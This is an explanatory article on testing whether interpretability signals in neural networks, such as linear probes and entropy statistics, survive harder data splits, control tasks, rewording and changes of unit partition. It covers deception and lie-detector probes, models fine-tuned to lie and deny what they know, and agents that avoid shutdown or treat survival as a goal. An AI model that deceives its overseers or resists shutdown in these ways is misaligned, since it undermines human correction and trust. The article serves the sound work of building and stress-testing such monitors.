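# Testing whether an internal signal in a neural network survives other partitions, interventions and encodings

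## What is a latent signal, and what would make it robust?

A latent signal is a number that researchers compute from the internal values of a neural network, or from a learned encoding of a system's behaviour, and take to indicate some property of that system. The property may be simple, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, or important for safety, such as whether an agent treats its own survival as a goal. Latent signals are among the main tools of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. They are useful largely because a system's behaviour often doesn't show whether it has the property. For example, two agents may both avoid shutdown, one because survival is its goal and the other because it has a task to finish.

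Such numbers are easy to produce, even by accident. A number that separates two groups of examples in one network and on one dataset may reflect the property, or it may reflect a quirk of the dataset, the network or the calculation.

### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units. For a given input, each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The activations of a whole layer form a list, or vector, usually written h. If a layer has two units, h is a point on a plane, and if it has four thousand, h is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies.

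A direction in that space is a fixed vector w, and an input's position along it is the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … . A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Properties need not correspond to single units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that each occupy one unit. Rotating the space by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both properties, but the two directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

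Since nobody usually knows the right direction in advance, researchers fit one. A probe is a separately trained predictor that reads a property from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general instrument and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network, since a probe takes its measurement without altering the model. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes

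score = w·h + b

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled examples. For several classes, Alain and Bengio compute one such score per class and convert the scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, which means that the procedure cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum.

Suppose a layer has two units, training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and the researcher scores four new sentences.

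| Sentence | Has the property? | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | no | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The usual summary of such results is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A scores above both C and D, and B scores above D but below C, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 3/4. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 is perfect separation with the sign reversed. Multiplying w and b by −1 would turn 0.75 into 0.25. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so adding ten to b changes every score but not the AUC. Four examples are far too few to rule out chance, because if the scores fell in random order, both positives would score above both negatives one time in six.

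### Three kinds of signal, and the choices behind each

A probe's score is the most familiar kind of latent signal. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method in language research, explains that the score depends on the original model, the data that trained it, the layer, the form of the probe, and a second labelled dataset for the probe. Researchers must also choose a property and have labels for it before the experiment begins, so probing can only test for properties that somebody already thought worth looking for.

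Other signals are found without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. It approximates h by a sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, in which most of the coefficients f are zero on any given input. The signal is the coefficient of one feature. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity of the sum, the training activations and the random seed. Somebody then names the feature after looking at the inputs on which it is active, which is a less rigorous way of applying labels than training a probe on them.

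A structural statistic describes how parts of a network relate to one another. The standard example is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

Here A and B might be two halves of a layer, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. In the smallest case, A and B are single on-off units, each on half the time. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit if they always agree, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits if they are independent.

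Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, built a signal of this structural kind. He recorded the movements of simulated agents on a ten-by-ten grid, trained a small model with eight hidden units on the records, split the units by index into the first four and last four, and computed the entropy of one half. Altman takes higher entropy as a sign of tighter coupling between the halves, and tighter coupling as a sign that the agent pursues survival for its own sake. The first inference needs an argument, because a fair coin has one bit of entropy whether or not it is coupled to anything. This method also involves many choices, including the type of model, the number of hidden units, where to split them, the seed and the thresholds. Altman reports an AUC of 1.0 with his chosen model and 0.000 with a simpler classical relative, which means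 that the simpler model also separated the two groups of agents perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order.

The encoder is the model or mapping whose internal values supply the signal. When researchers probe a language model, the encoder is the language model itself, but in Altman's experiment it is a second model fitted to recorded behaviour. The calculation doesn't use the agents' own internals, so the resulting number may reflect the encoder as much as the agent.

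### Readable, used, general

People often make at least three claims about a latent signal without separating them. The first is that the property is readable, meaning that a predictor of some stated kind can recover it from the activations. Performance on unseen examples helps test this, provided the way the examples are divided gives the predictor no shortcut. The second is that the model uses the property, so that its behaviour depends on what the predictor recovers. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to activations, weights or inputs made to observe its effect. The third is that the finding is general and holds in other models or under other encoders. To support this, researchers have to compute the signal again in those settings.

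How readable a signal is depends on the predictor used to read it. A later layer cannot contain more information about the correct label than the layer that feeds it, by a basic theorem of information theory. Yet when Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The deeper layers had made the information easier for a linear predictor to extract. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes in general terms. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single unit stores two properties as h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear predictor explains only half the variance of each property. A decoder that reads positive values as the first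 property and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, and it explains about 99% of the variance at p = 0.01.

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even when the model does not use that property. Early probing studies often treated good probe performance as evidence about how a model does its job, and some researchers held that a linear probe, because it is simple, would find the features the model relies on. Belinkov's survey explains why good performance is not enough to show this. The model is first trained on its own task, and the probe is then trained on a different task using the model's frozen activations, so the probe's score does not take the model's output into account. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy had already trained models on data in which the probed property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task,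 and found that probes could still learn to predict it.

The intervention studies available to Belinkov disagreed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's performance on sentences that test number agreement. Elazar and colleagues used erasure, which removes the information a given class of probe could read, and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss of performance. These results suggest that probes sometimes find information a model uses, but that the score alone does not show whether the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) extends this warning to sparse autoencoders, where neither accurate reconstruction nor ease of interpretation guarantees that a feature has a causal role.

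In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) cleanly separated what probes can decode from what a model uses by choosing a task whose solution they knew. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to close nested brackets in the right order, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. On harder versions of the task, probes recovered the nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but removing the depth directions from the activations did not lower accuracy. Attention is the mechanism by which one position in the sequence draws on another. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link.

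Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the depth and distance directions, which are readable but not necessary, still help compute where attention goes. The models had two layers and one attention head each, and it is untested whether larger models behave the same way.

A study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, bears on generality as well. They took models that handle both text and images, subtracted the average representation of images from that of text to obtain a direction v, and then removed each activation's component along v while the model worked on text alone:

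h ← h − (h·v)v

In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Zhang and colleagues tried the approach in ten configurations from six model families, adjusting the strength of removal and the place where they computed v to suit each design. Nine showed the selective damage with the standard construction of v, and the tenth showed it only with a different one. The method and the qualitative pattern carried over, but the researchers caution against comparing effect sizes across models. In two of the systems, probes could read spatial information in the image-understanding pathway, but removing the directions and subspaces tested there never produced the same selective effect.

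Shi and colleagues use a finer scale, which grades claims about a feature in six levels, from "some decoder does better than a guess made without the activations" to "the account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in fitting it". Readability corresponds to the bottom two levels, and use corresponds to the top two. None of the six levels concerns other models, which is a good reason to keep generality as a separate claim.

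### Robustness as invariance under stated changes

"Robust" is an incomplete word until somebody says what the signal is robust to. Let c stand for the full list of choices behind a result: model, layer, data, probe, seed and so on. Let S(c) be the result, for instance an AUC. Let T be a set of changes, each of which turns c into some other list t(c). The signal is robust with respect to T, at tolerance ε, if

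|S(t(c)) − S(c)| ≤ ε for every change t in T.

The choice of S can determine whether a signal counts as robust. Altman's two models gave AUCs of 1.0 and 0.000, so swapping the encoder moved the result from one end of the scale to the other if S is AUC, but changed nothing if S is distance from 0.5. A researcher who picked S after seeing both numbers could report either perfect robustness or total failure, so S, T and ε all need fixing beforehand.

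Which changes belong in T depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model represents the sentiment of film reviews, the signal should survive a new sample of reviews, a new random seed for the probe and a rewording that keeps the sentiment, but not an edit that turns praise into complaint. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced a testing scheme for language software that covers both kinds of change. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one place name for another, and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should matter and checks that the prediction moves in the expected direction. The scheme tests outputs, but the same two kinds of test suit internal signals.

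Invariance is worthless without the second kind of test. A "signal" that returns 0.8 for every input passes every invariance test, but its AUC is exactly 0.5 when ties count as half. Some methods for making saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and, separately, retrained the network on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods still produced much the same maps, because the stable features came from the image. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information from a classifier.

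Probes have a milder form of the problem. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier, with random weights, cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar result for language: a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, a standard language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The property is readable in both cases, so the probes aren't wrong. But if the claim is that training gave the network a representation of sentiment, randomising the weights should clearly weaken the signal. The weaker claim, that sentiment can be recovered from text passed through some network, doesn't depend on training, so the signal should survive randomisation.

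"Partition" has two meanings here. A data partition divides the examples into training and test sets, groups or classes. A unit partition divides the network's units or directions into parts so that a researcher can compute a statistic between them, and is called a bipartition when there are two parts. Both kinds need testing. A probe that does well on a random split of the data may fail when the test set consists of whole topics or sources held out from training. This concern motivates harder splits and control tasks, in which the labels are random. A structural statistic depends on its examples in the same way, and also on how the units are divided. There are 35 ways to divide eight units into two equal halves, and Altman's definition uses one of them.

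## Does the signal survive harder divisions of the data?

Researchers test a probe by training it on some labelled examples and scoring it on others. The easiest method is to choose the test examples at random, which shows whether the probe has only memorised its training examples. But the two sets still share questions, phrasing and origin, so a cue that correlates with the label by accident in one set will also do so in the other. Harder divisions remove these shared features, roughly in this order.

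| Division | How it works | Confound it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual examples go to either side by chance | Memorised examples |
| Grouped by source question | All answers to one question stay on the same side | Topic words and other features of a question |
| Held-out template | The test set uses new wording or a new format | A stock phrase, instruction or style that goes with the label |
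| Held-out dataset | A whole source of examples is absent from training | Quirks of collection, such as length or labelling method |
| Held-out task | The model does a different kind of work in the test set | Cues that predict the label in one kind of work only |
| Matched pairs | The two examples in a pair differ only in the property | Any other difference between the classes, such as the prompt |

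### From random splits to grouped ones

Suppose a researcher asks a language model six questions and samples ten answers to each. Nine of the ten answers are deceptive for each of the questions about a loan, an insurance claim and a used car, compared with one of the ten for each of the questions about a garden, a recipe and the weather. A probe that detects only the topic word would give every answer about the loan the same high score and every answer about the garden the same low score.

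Under a random split all six topic words turn up in training. A deceptive answer then gets a high score with probability 0.9 and an honest answer with probability 0.1. Counting ties as half,

AUC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

which looks like a good deception detector. If the researcher instead holds out every answer about the loan and the garden, neither word occurs in training and the probe has no weight for either. Every test answer gets the same score, b, and the AUC is 0.5. A probe that had found something about deception itself, which varies among the ten answers to a single question, would still work.

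Grouping the data can push a probe's score below chance by changing the balance of the training set. If the researcher leaves out only the loan question, 21 of the remaining 50 answers are deceptive, so a probe given an unfamiliar word will tend to predict "honest" and be wrong nine times in ten. A score below chance in this kind of test therefore need not mean that the signal has reversed.

Keeping related examples on the same side of a split sometimes changes accuracy very little. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct chain of reasoning by the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, cut off the rest, and made the model continue from there. They trained probes to predict from its hidden states (the activations at a given layer and position) whether it would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. A single question could supply up to 15 altered chains, so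 a random split would put chains from the same question in both the training and test sets. Switching from grouped to ungrouped cross-validation changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Leakage between chains from the same question therefore explains little of these probes' accuracy, though grouping by question doesn't remove other shortcuts.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe trained on a small dataset can overfit even when the data contain no shortcuts. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) recorded the hidden states of three language models just before they began to answer, and trained linear probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. Each combination of model, benchmark and prompt had 200 questions, with 120 used for training and 40 for testing, and each example had tens of thousands of features. A linear probe with more features than examples can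 generally fit any labelling of them, including a random one, so the training AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in all 18 combinations are almost no evidence that the hidden states predict correctness.

The test AUCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.86. For Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, the probe had a training AUC of 1.00 but a test AUC of 0.48 when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the test AUC was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.95). Some of the probes did find a signal, since the whole interval lay above 0.5 in six of the 17 combinations that had one, before any correction for the number of analyses. But the estimates are unstable. For Mistral-7B on the AQUA-RAT maths questions with step-by-step prompting, one of Vera's tables gives an AUC of 0.75 and another gives 0.54.

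Vera also ran a shuffled-label control, randomly permuting the training labels and retraining the probe. This breaks any link between the activations and the property, so any remaining performance comes from luck or a fault in the procedure. The shuffled AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.60, which is evidence against a gross fault but also shows how far from 0.5 a probe's AUC can be here without any signal. The combination with a shuffled AUC of 0.60 had an AUC of 0.50 with the real labels. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a distribution to compare the real score with.

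Shuffling cannot expose the topic-word probe, however. Permuting the labels destroys the link between topic and label along with everything else, so the shuffled probe falls to chance and the real one looks sound. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control that keeps such a shortcut available. They were studying probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, but a probe can still do well on new sentences by recognising each word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

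selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on parts of speech, and it could have got most of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

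Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

For the six questions above, the corresponding control would give all ten answers to a question the same random label. Under a random split, the topic-word probe would then score 100%, compared with 90% on the real labels, so its selectivity would be −10 points.

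*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts these controls to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether activation patching, here copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run, will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can still use each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot fully explain their scores.

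Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads parts of speech out of a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy depends on the probe alone. A network that represents words distinctly makes random tags easier to memorise, so some of the control score reflects the network. A control task therefore works best alongside other baselines, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

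### New wording and new datasets

A probe may pass a grouped split and still depend on a prompt template. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using questions from geography, science and history. Training the probe on one subject and testing it on another always gave an AUC of 1.0. That rules out topic words as the explanation. But the lies in all three subjects shared a prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

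Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models under eight changes of style. Probes with standard training were fragile, and more so in larger models. Training on several styles raised the average AUC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models. The models therefore contained a deception signal that generalised across styles, but standard training did not isolate it because the training data was too narrow.

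Typing errors are a milder change of wording and usually leave the user's intention intact. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. They then edited the test prompts in two ways. Local edits introduced about three small slips per message, mostly near the end, such as a mistyped last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. Distributed edits put a typo in every second word. They measured detection as the share of malicious prompts caught with the threshold set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

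When messages were edited locally, the detection rate of a linear probe that reads only the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a fixed false-alarm rate. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. With a tolerance of 0.01, the probe is robust if the result S is AUC but not if S is the detection rate, which better reflects how someone would use the probe.

A small neural network, or MLP, that averages over the whole message lost just 0.30 points under the same local edits, so a test using only those edits would have ranked it first of the five designs. Under distributed edits it lost 16.81 points, the most of any design. Averaging dilutes an error at one position but does not protect against errors throughout the message. Probes that weight some tokens more than others, through attention or by picking out the highest values, lost about 0.5 points under local edits and just under 4 under distributed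 edits.

The distributed condition is a less clean test of invariance because distributed edits change the model's response more often. David and colleagues had another language model judge whether responses to clean and edited prompts were equivalent. They were in 82–96% of cases under local edits, depending on the model and type of prompt, but in only 50–76% under distributed edits. The score of a probe meant to predict the model's behavior could therefore legitimately change. But if the probe is meant to detect what the user wants, its score should stay steady, because the judge found the intention preserved in 94.6% of all pairs.

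A typo rotates the hidden state at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore addressed the local failure by appending a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens and retraining the probe to read the end of it, which cut the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. Training on prompts with random typos was less effective, leaving a loss of 3.7 points.

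All of these losses are much smaller than the loss from moving to a new dataset. When David and colleagues held out one dataset at a time, AUC dropped from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across the five designs, even without any typos. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, the last-token probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### New tasks: the ProbeDrift evaluation

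Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of these harder splits in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Using their ProbeDrift framework, they trained more than 2,000 probes to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They kept the test sets and the amount of training data fixed while making the training data less similar to the test data in five steps.

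They measure performance with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). An evaluator discards answers in order of the probe's uncertainty and tracks the average quality of those that remain, which traces a curve. With A for the area under that curve,

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

so 1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and negative values are worse than random. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where each number is an average over three test datasets.

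| Training data | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

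The middle-layer and last-layer probes perform fairly similarly on the dataset they were trained on, but very differently on others. A more elaborate probe built on attention patterns matched the middle-layer probe when trained and tested on the same dataset, scoring 0.63, but fell to −0.36 when trained on one dataset from a different task. Probe design choices that barely matter under an ordinary split can therefore determine whether a signal transfers.

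The decline isn't steady. For short answers, the middle-layer probe did better when trained on several datasets from a different task than when trained on one dataset from the same task, and the ordering was the same for Gemma-2-9B. Variety in the training data may matter more than similarity to the test data. Stacey and colleagues warn that their five settings also differ in answer length and task difficulty, so nobody can attribute the losses to a single cause.

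A simple baseline, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, needs no training and scored 0.57 on short answers in every row. Only one of the existing probing methods tested on short answers beat this baseline outside its own dataset. It scored 0.59, in one setting and on one of the two models. Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that relies more on the baseline the further an example lies from the training data. The hybrid scored 0.61 in that same setting but only matched the baseline after larger shifts. On long answers, the baseline was useless, scoring −0.01.

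Despite these failures, linear probes trained and tested within each dataset could still do well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. But the relation between hidden states and correctness changed across datasets, so a direction that predicted correctness in one dataset did not necessarily predict it in another.

### What the text gives away

Activations depend on the text a model processes, so a probe may only be detecting features of the text itself. A control for this is a classifier that uses only the text, along with simpler baselines such as text length. If these perform as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations add anything.

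Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran this comparison on agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. A run counts as failed if the final database is wrong, even if the agent has ended it with a polite reply. Their internal signal is a distance, computed without any failure labels:

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here h is the agent's activation vector before a step, d is its number of dimensions, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over successful runs. A run's score is its largest z. The text baseline applies the same idea to sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise the agent's turns.

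On 660 runs, the internal signal had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for the text baseline and 0.640 for transcript length. Counting steps gave 0.716, uncomfortably close to the internal signal's AUC. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the signal that length could predict, the remainder had an AUC of 0.679.

In an earlier set of runs, where GPT-4o played the customer, the text baseline scored 0.805, slightly above the internal signal's 0.781. When an open model replaced GPT-4o, with the same method of generating text, the baseline fell to 0.547 and the internal signal rose to 0.810. The baseline encodes only the agent's turns, so the change must have affected it through the agent's replies. One replacement is weak evidence of robustness in general, but the GPT-4o runs alone would not have shown the internal signal's advantage.

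### Lie detectors and matched pairs

Probes for deception and truthfulness have gone through more of these tests than most probes have. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting examples, such as the same true statement following an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated this work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%, which is still far above chance.

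Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 open models, using 64 prompts that induce lies for various reasons and 64 that induce honesty. Two detectors were activation probes, one used the probabilities of the model's answers, and one was a language model that reads the chain of thought. All four tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging because earlier evidence had suggested that probes might fail on such models.

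Lies were much harder to detect in models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 such models, including one that treats the user as female when translating into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 for prompted lies in the corresponding base models. On the trained models, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The detector that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose hidden beliefs were visible there.

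When a model is prompted to lie, the prompt itself is a confound, and testing on a new topic or dataset may not remove it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), models answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones by recognising the character's prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test that sets truth against obedience, in which the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples.

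| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
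| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that did well with separate prompts fell below chance with a shared one. The probe trained on honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt scored about the same with both, as expected, since the prompt did not distinguish the two kinds of answer in its training data. The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include cases where the obedient answer is false, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 with the shared prompt is better evidence, because none of its training examples involved the kind of characters used in that test.

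Placing a true answer after a flat-earther's prompt removes the difference in prompts, but it also makes the true answer less likely and less obedient than the false one, so some of the drop could come from either change. Obedience can't explain every case, since the probe with the worst score on the obedience test was among the steadiest with the shared prompt. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed tests for obedience, likelihood and the character's stated belief almost perfectly, yet had an AUC of 0.171 with the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds remain to be found.

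### Moving the boundary between the classes

Those AUCs also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as a statement that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. A lie could instead be defined as a statement that contradicts the beliefs of the character the model is playing. With the shared prompt, this definition swaps the two labels and changes the follow-up probe's AUC from 0.328 to 0.672. When each answer follows its own prompt, every answer agrees with the character who gives it, so the dataset contains no lies and the AUC is undefined.

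Cooney and colleagues raise a related problem for fine-tuned models. A model trained to produce a false statement may have come to believe it or may produce it by reflex, and neither is a lie under the usual definition. In seven existing families of models trained to deceive, they found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. If a probe detects no lie in such a model, the probe may have failed or the model may not have been lying.

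Relabelling the data can affect a probe's accuracy far more than a harder split does. Jia and Mu first labelled their continuations with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" as signs of a correction. A probe predicted the three classes with 99.9% accuracy. When a language model assigned the labels instead, the same kind of probe on the same features reached 75.0%. The keyword labels depended partly on which kind of error the researchers had inserted, which the probe could detect. Grouping by question would not reveal this, because the same kinds of error occur in every group.

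The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it remained unclear. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the labelling prompt. The distinction between following the error and not following it was much clearer. Two human annotators, working independently, agreed on it in all 500 cases they read. Its stability across prompts is not evidence, because Jia and Mu relabelled only the continuations that did not follow the error.

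For correctness probes, the division between good and bad answers depends on how answers are judged. Stacey and colleagues compared an automatic factual-consistency score with a language model's verdict. On long answers, a probe trained and evaluated with the consistency score had a PRR of 0.39 on its home dataset. A probe trained on the language model's verdicts and evaluated with the consistency score had a PRR of −0.08. Although both labels are supposed to represent correctness, the probe trained on verdicts was useless for predicting the consistency score.

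"Deceptive" may also be too broad a class for a single direction to capture. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a universal probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest a similar gain is possible when the type of deception is known in advance. The choice of instruction pair used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in performance.

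The negative class deserves as much care as the positive one. Since AUC is an average over pairs, it splits exactly when the negatives are a mixture. If a share q of them are hard to tell from the positives, then

AUC = q × AUC_hard + (1 − q) × AUC_easy

Suppose that 90% of the honest examples are plain statements of fact, on which a lie probe has an AUC of 0.99, and 10% are sincere mistakes, on which it is at chance. The overall AUC is 0.941, but the same probe would score 0.50 if sincere mistakes were the only negatives. Easy positives can raise the overall AUC in the same way. When Naagarajan and Streif dropped every run with a tool error, leaving only failures with no outward sign, their internal signal had an AUC of 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720). That subset pools two sets of runs, so the comparison with 0.787 is rough, but an internal signal would be most useful for these silent failures.

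## Does the result depend on where the network is divided into parts?

A statistic computed between two parts of a network can be high for one way of dividing the units and zero for another, even with the same network and data.

### What the entropy of one part leaves out

In physicists' notation, with S for entropy and AB for the two parts together, the mutual information between parts A and B is

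I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

If A and B are fair coins, the entropy S(A) is 1 bit whether the coins are independent and share 0 bits or always match and share 1 bit. High entropy in one part therefore doesn't establish strong dependence between the parts. Low entropy does rule it out, because two non-quantum variables cannot share more information than either contains.

In quantum physics, the entropy of one part measures entanglement if the whole is in a pure state, meaning that the state of the whole has no uncertainty and S(AB) = 0. In a classical system, if the whole has no uncertainty, neither do its parts. In a quantum system, the parts can still be uncertain, and they are exactly when they are entangled. For a pure state, S(A) = S(B) and I(A:B) = 2S(A), so S(A) is enough to measure the coupling. When the whole is not pure, the entropy of a part may come from randomness alone. For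 example, two independent qubits (quantum bits), each in a completely random state, have S(A) = 1 bit and no entanglement. Using the entropy of one half as a measure of coupling, as Altman does, therefore requires either showing that the whole is pure or measuring S(AB) too.

Mutual information is also better suited to activations, which are continuous. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, note that the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale. Doubling a unit's activations adds one bit to their entropy. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of A alone or of B alone, but it can change under one that mixes the two.

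### How much the choice of cut can matter

Eight units have 2⁷ − 1 = 127 bipartitions, or cuts, of which 35 are balanced, with four units on each side. The mutual information between the two sides can depend on the cut. For example, if units 1 to 4 are each on or off with equal probability, independently of one another, and units 5 to 8 copy units 1 to 4 in order, then the mutual information across a cut, in bits, is the number of copying pairs it separates.

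| Pairs separated | Number of balanced cuts | Entropy of one half | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 24 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 8 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Splitting these units by index, with the first four in one part and the last four in the other, gives the maximum of 4 bits. The same split would have given 0 if unit 2 had copied unit 1, unit 4 had copied unit 3, and so on. But the order of units within an ordinary layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes.

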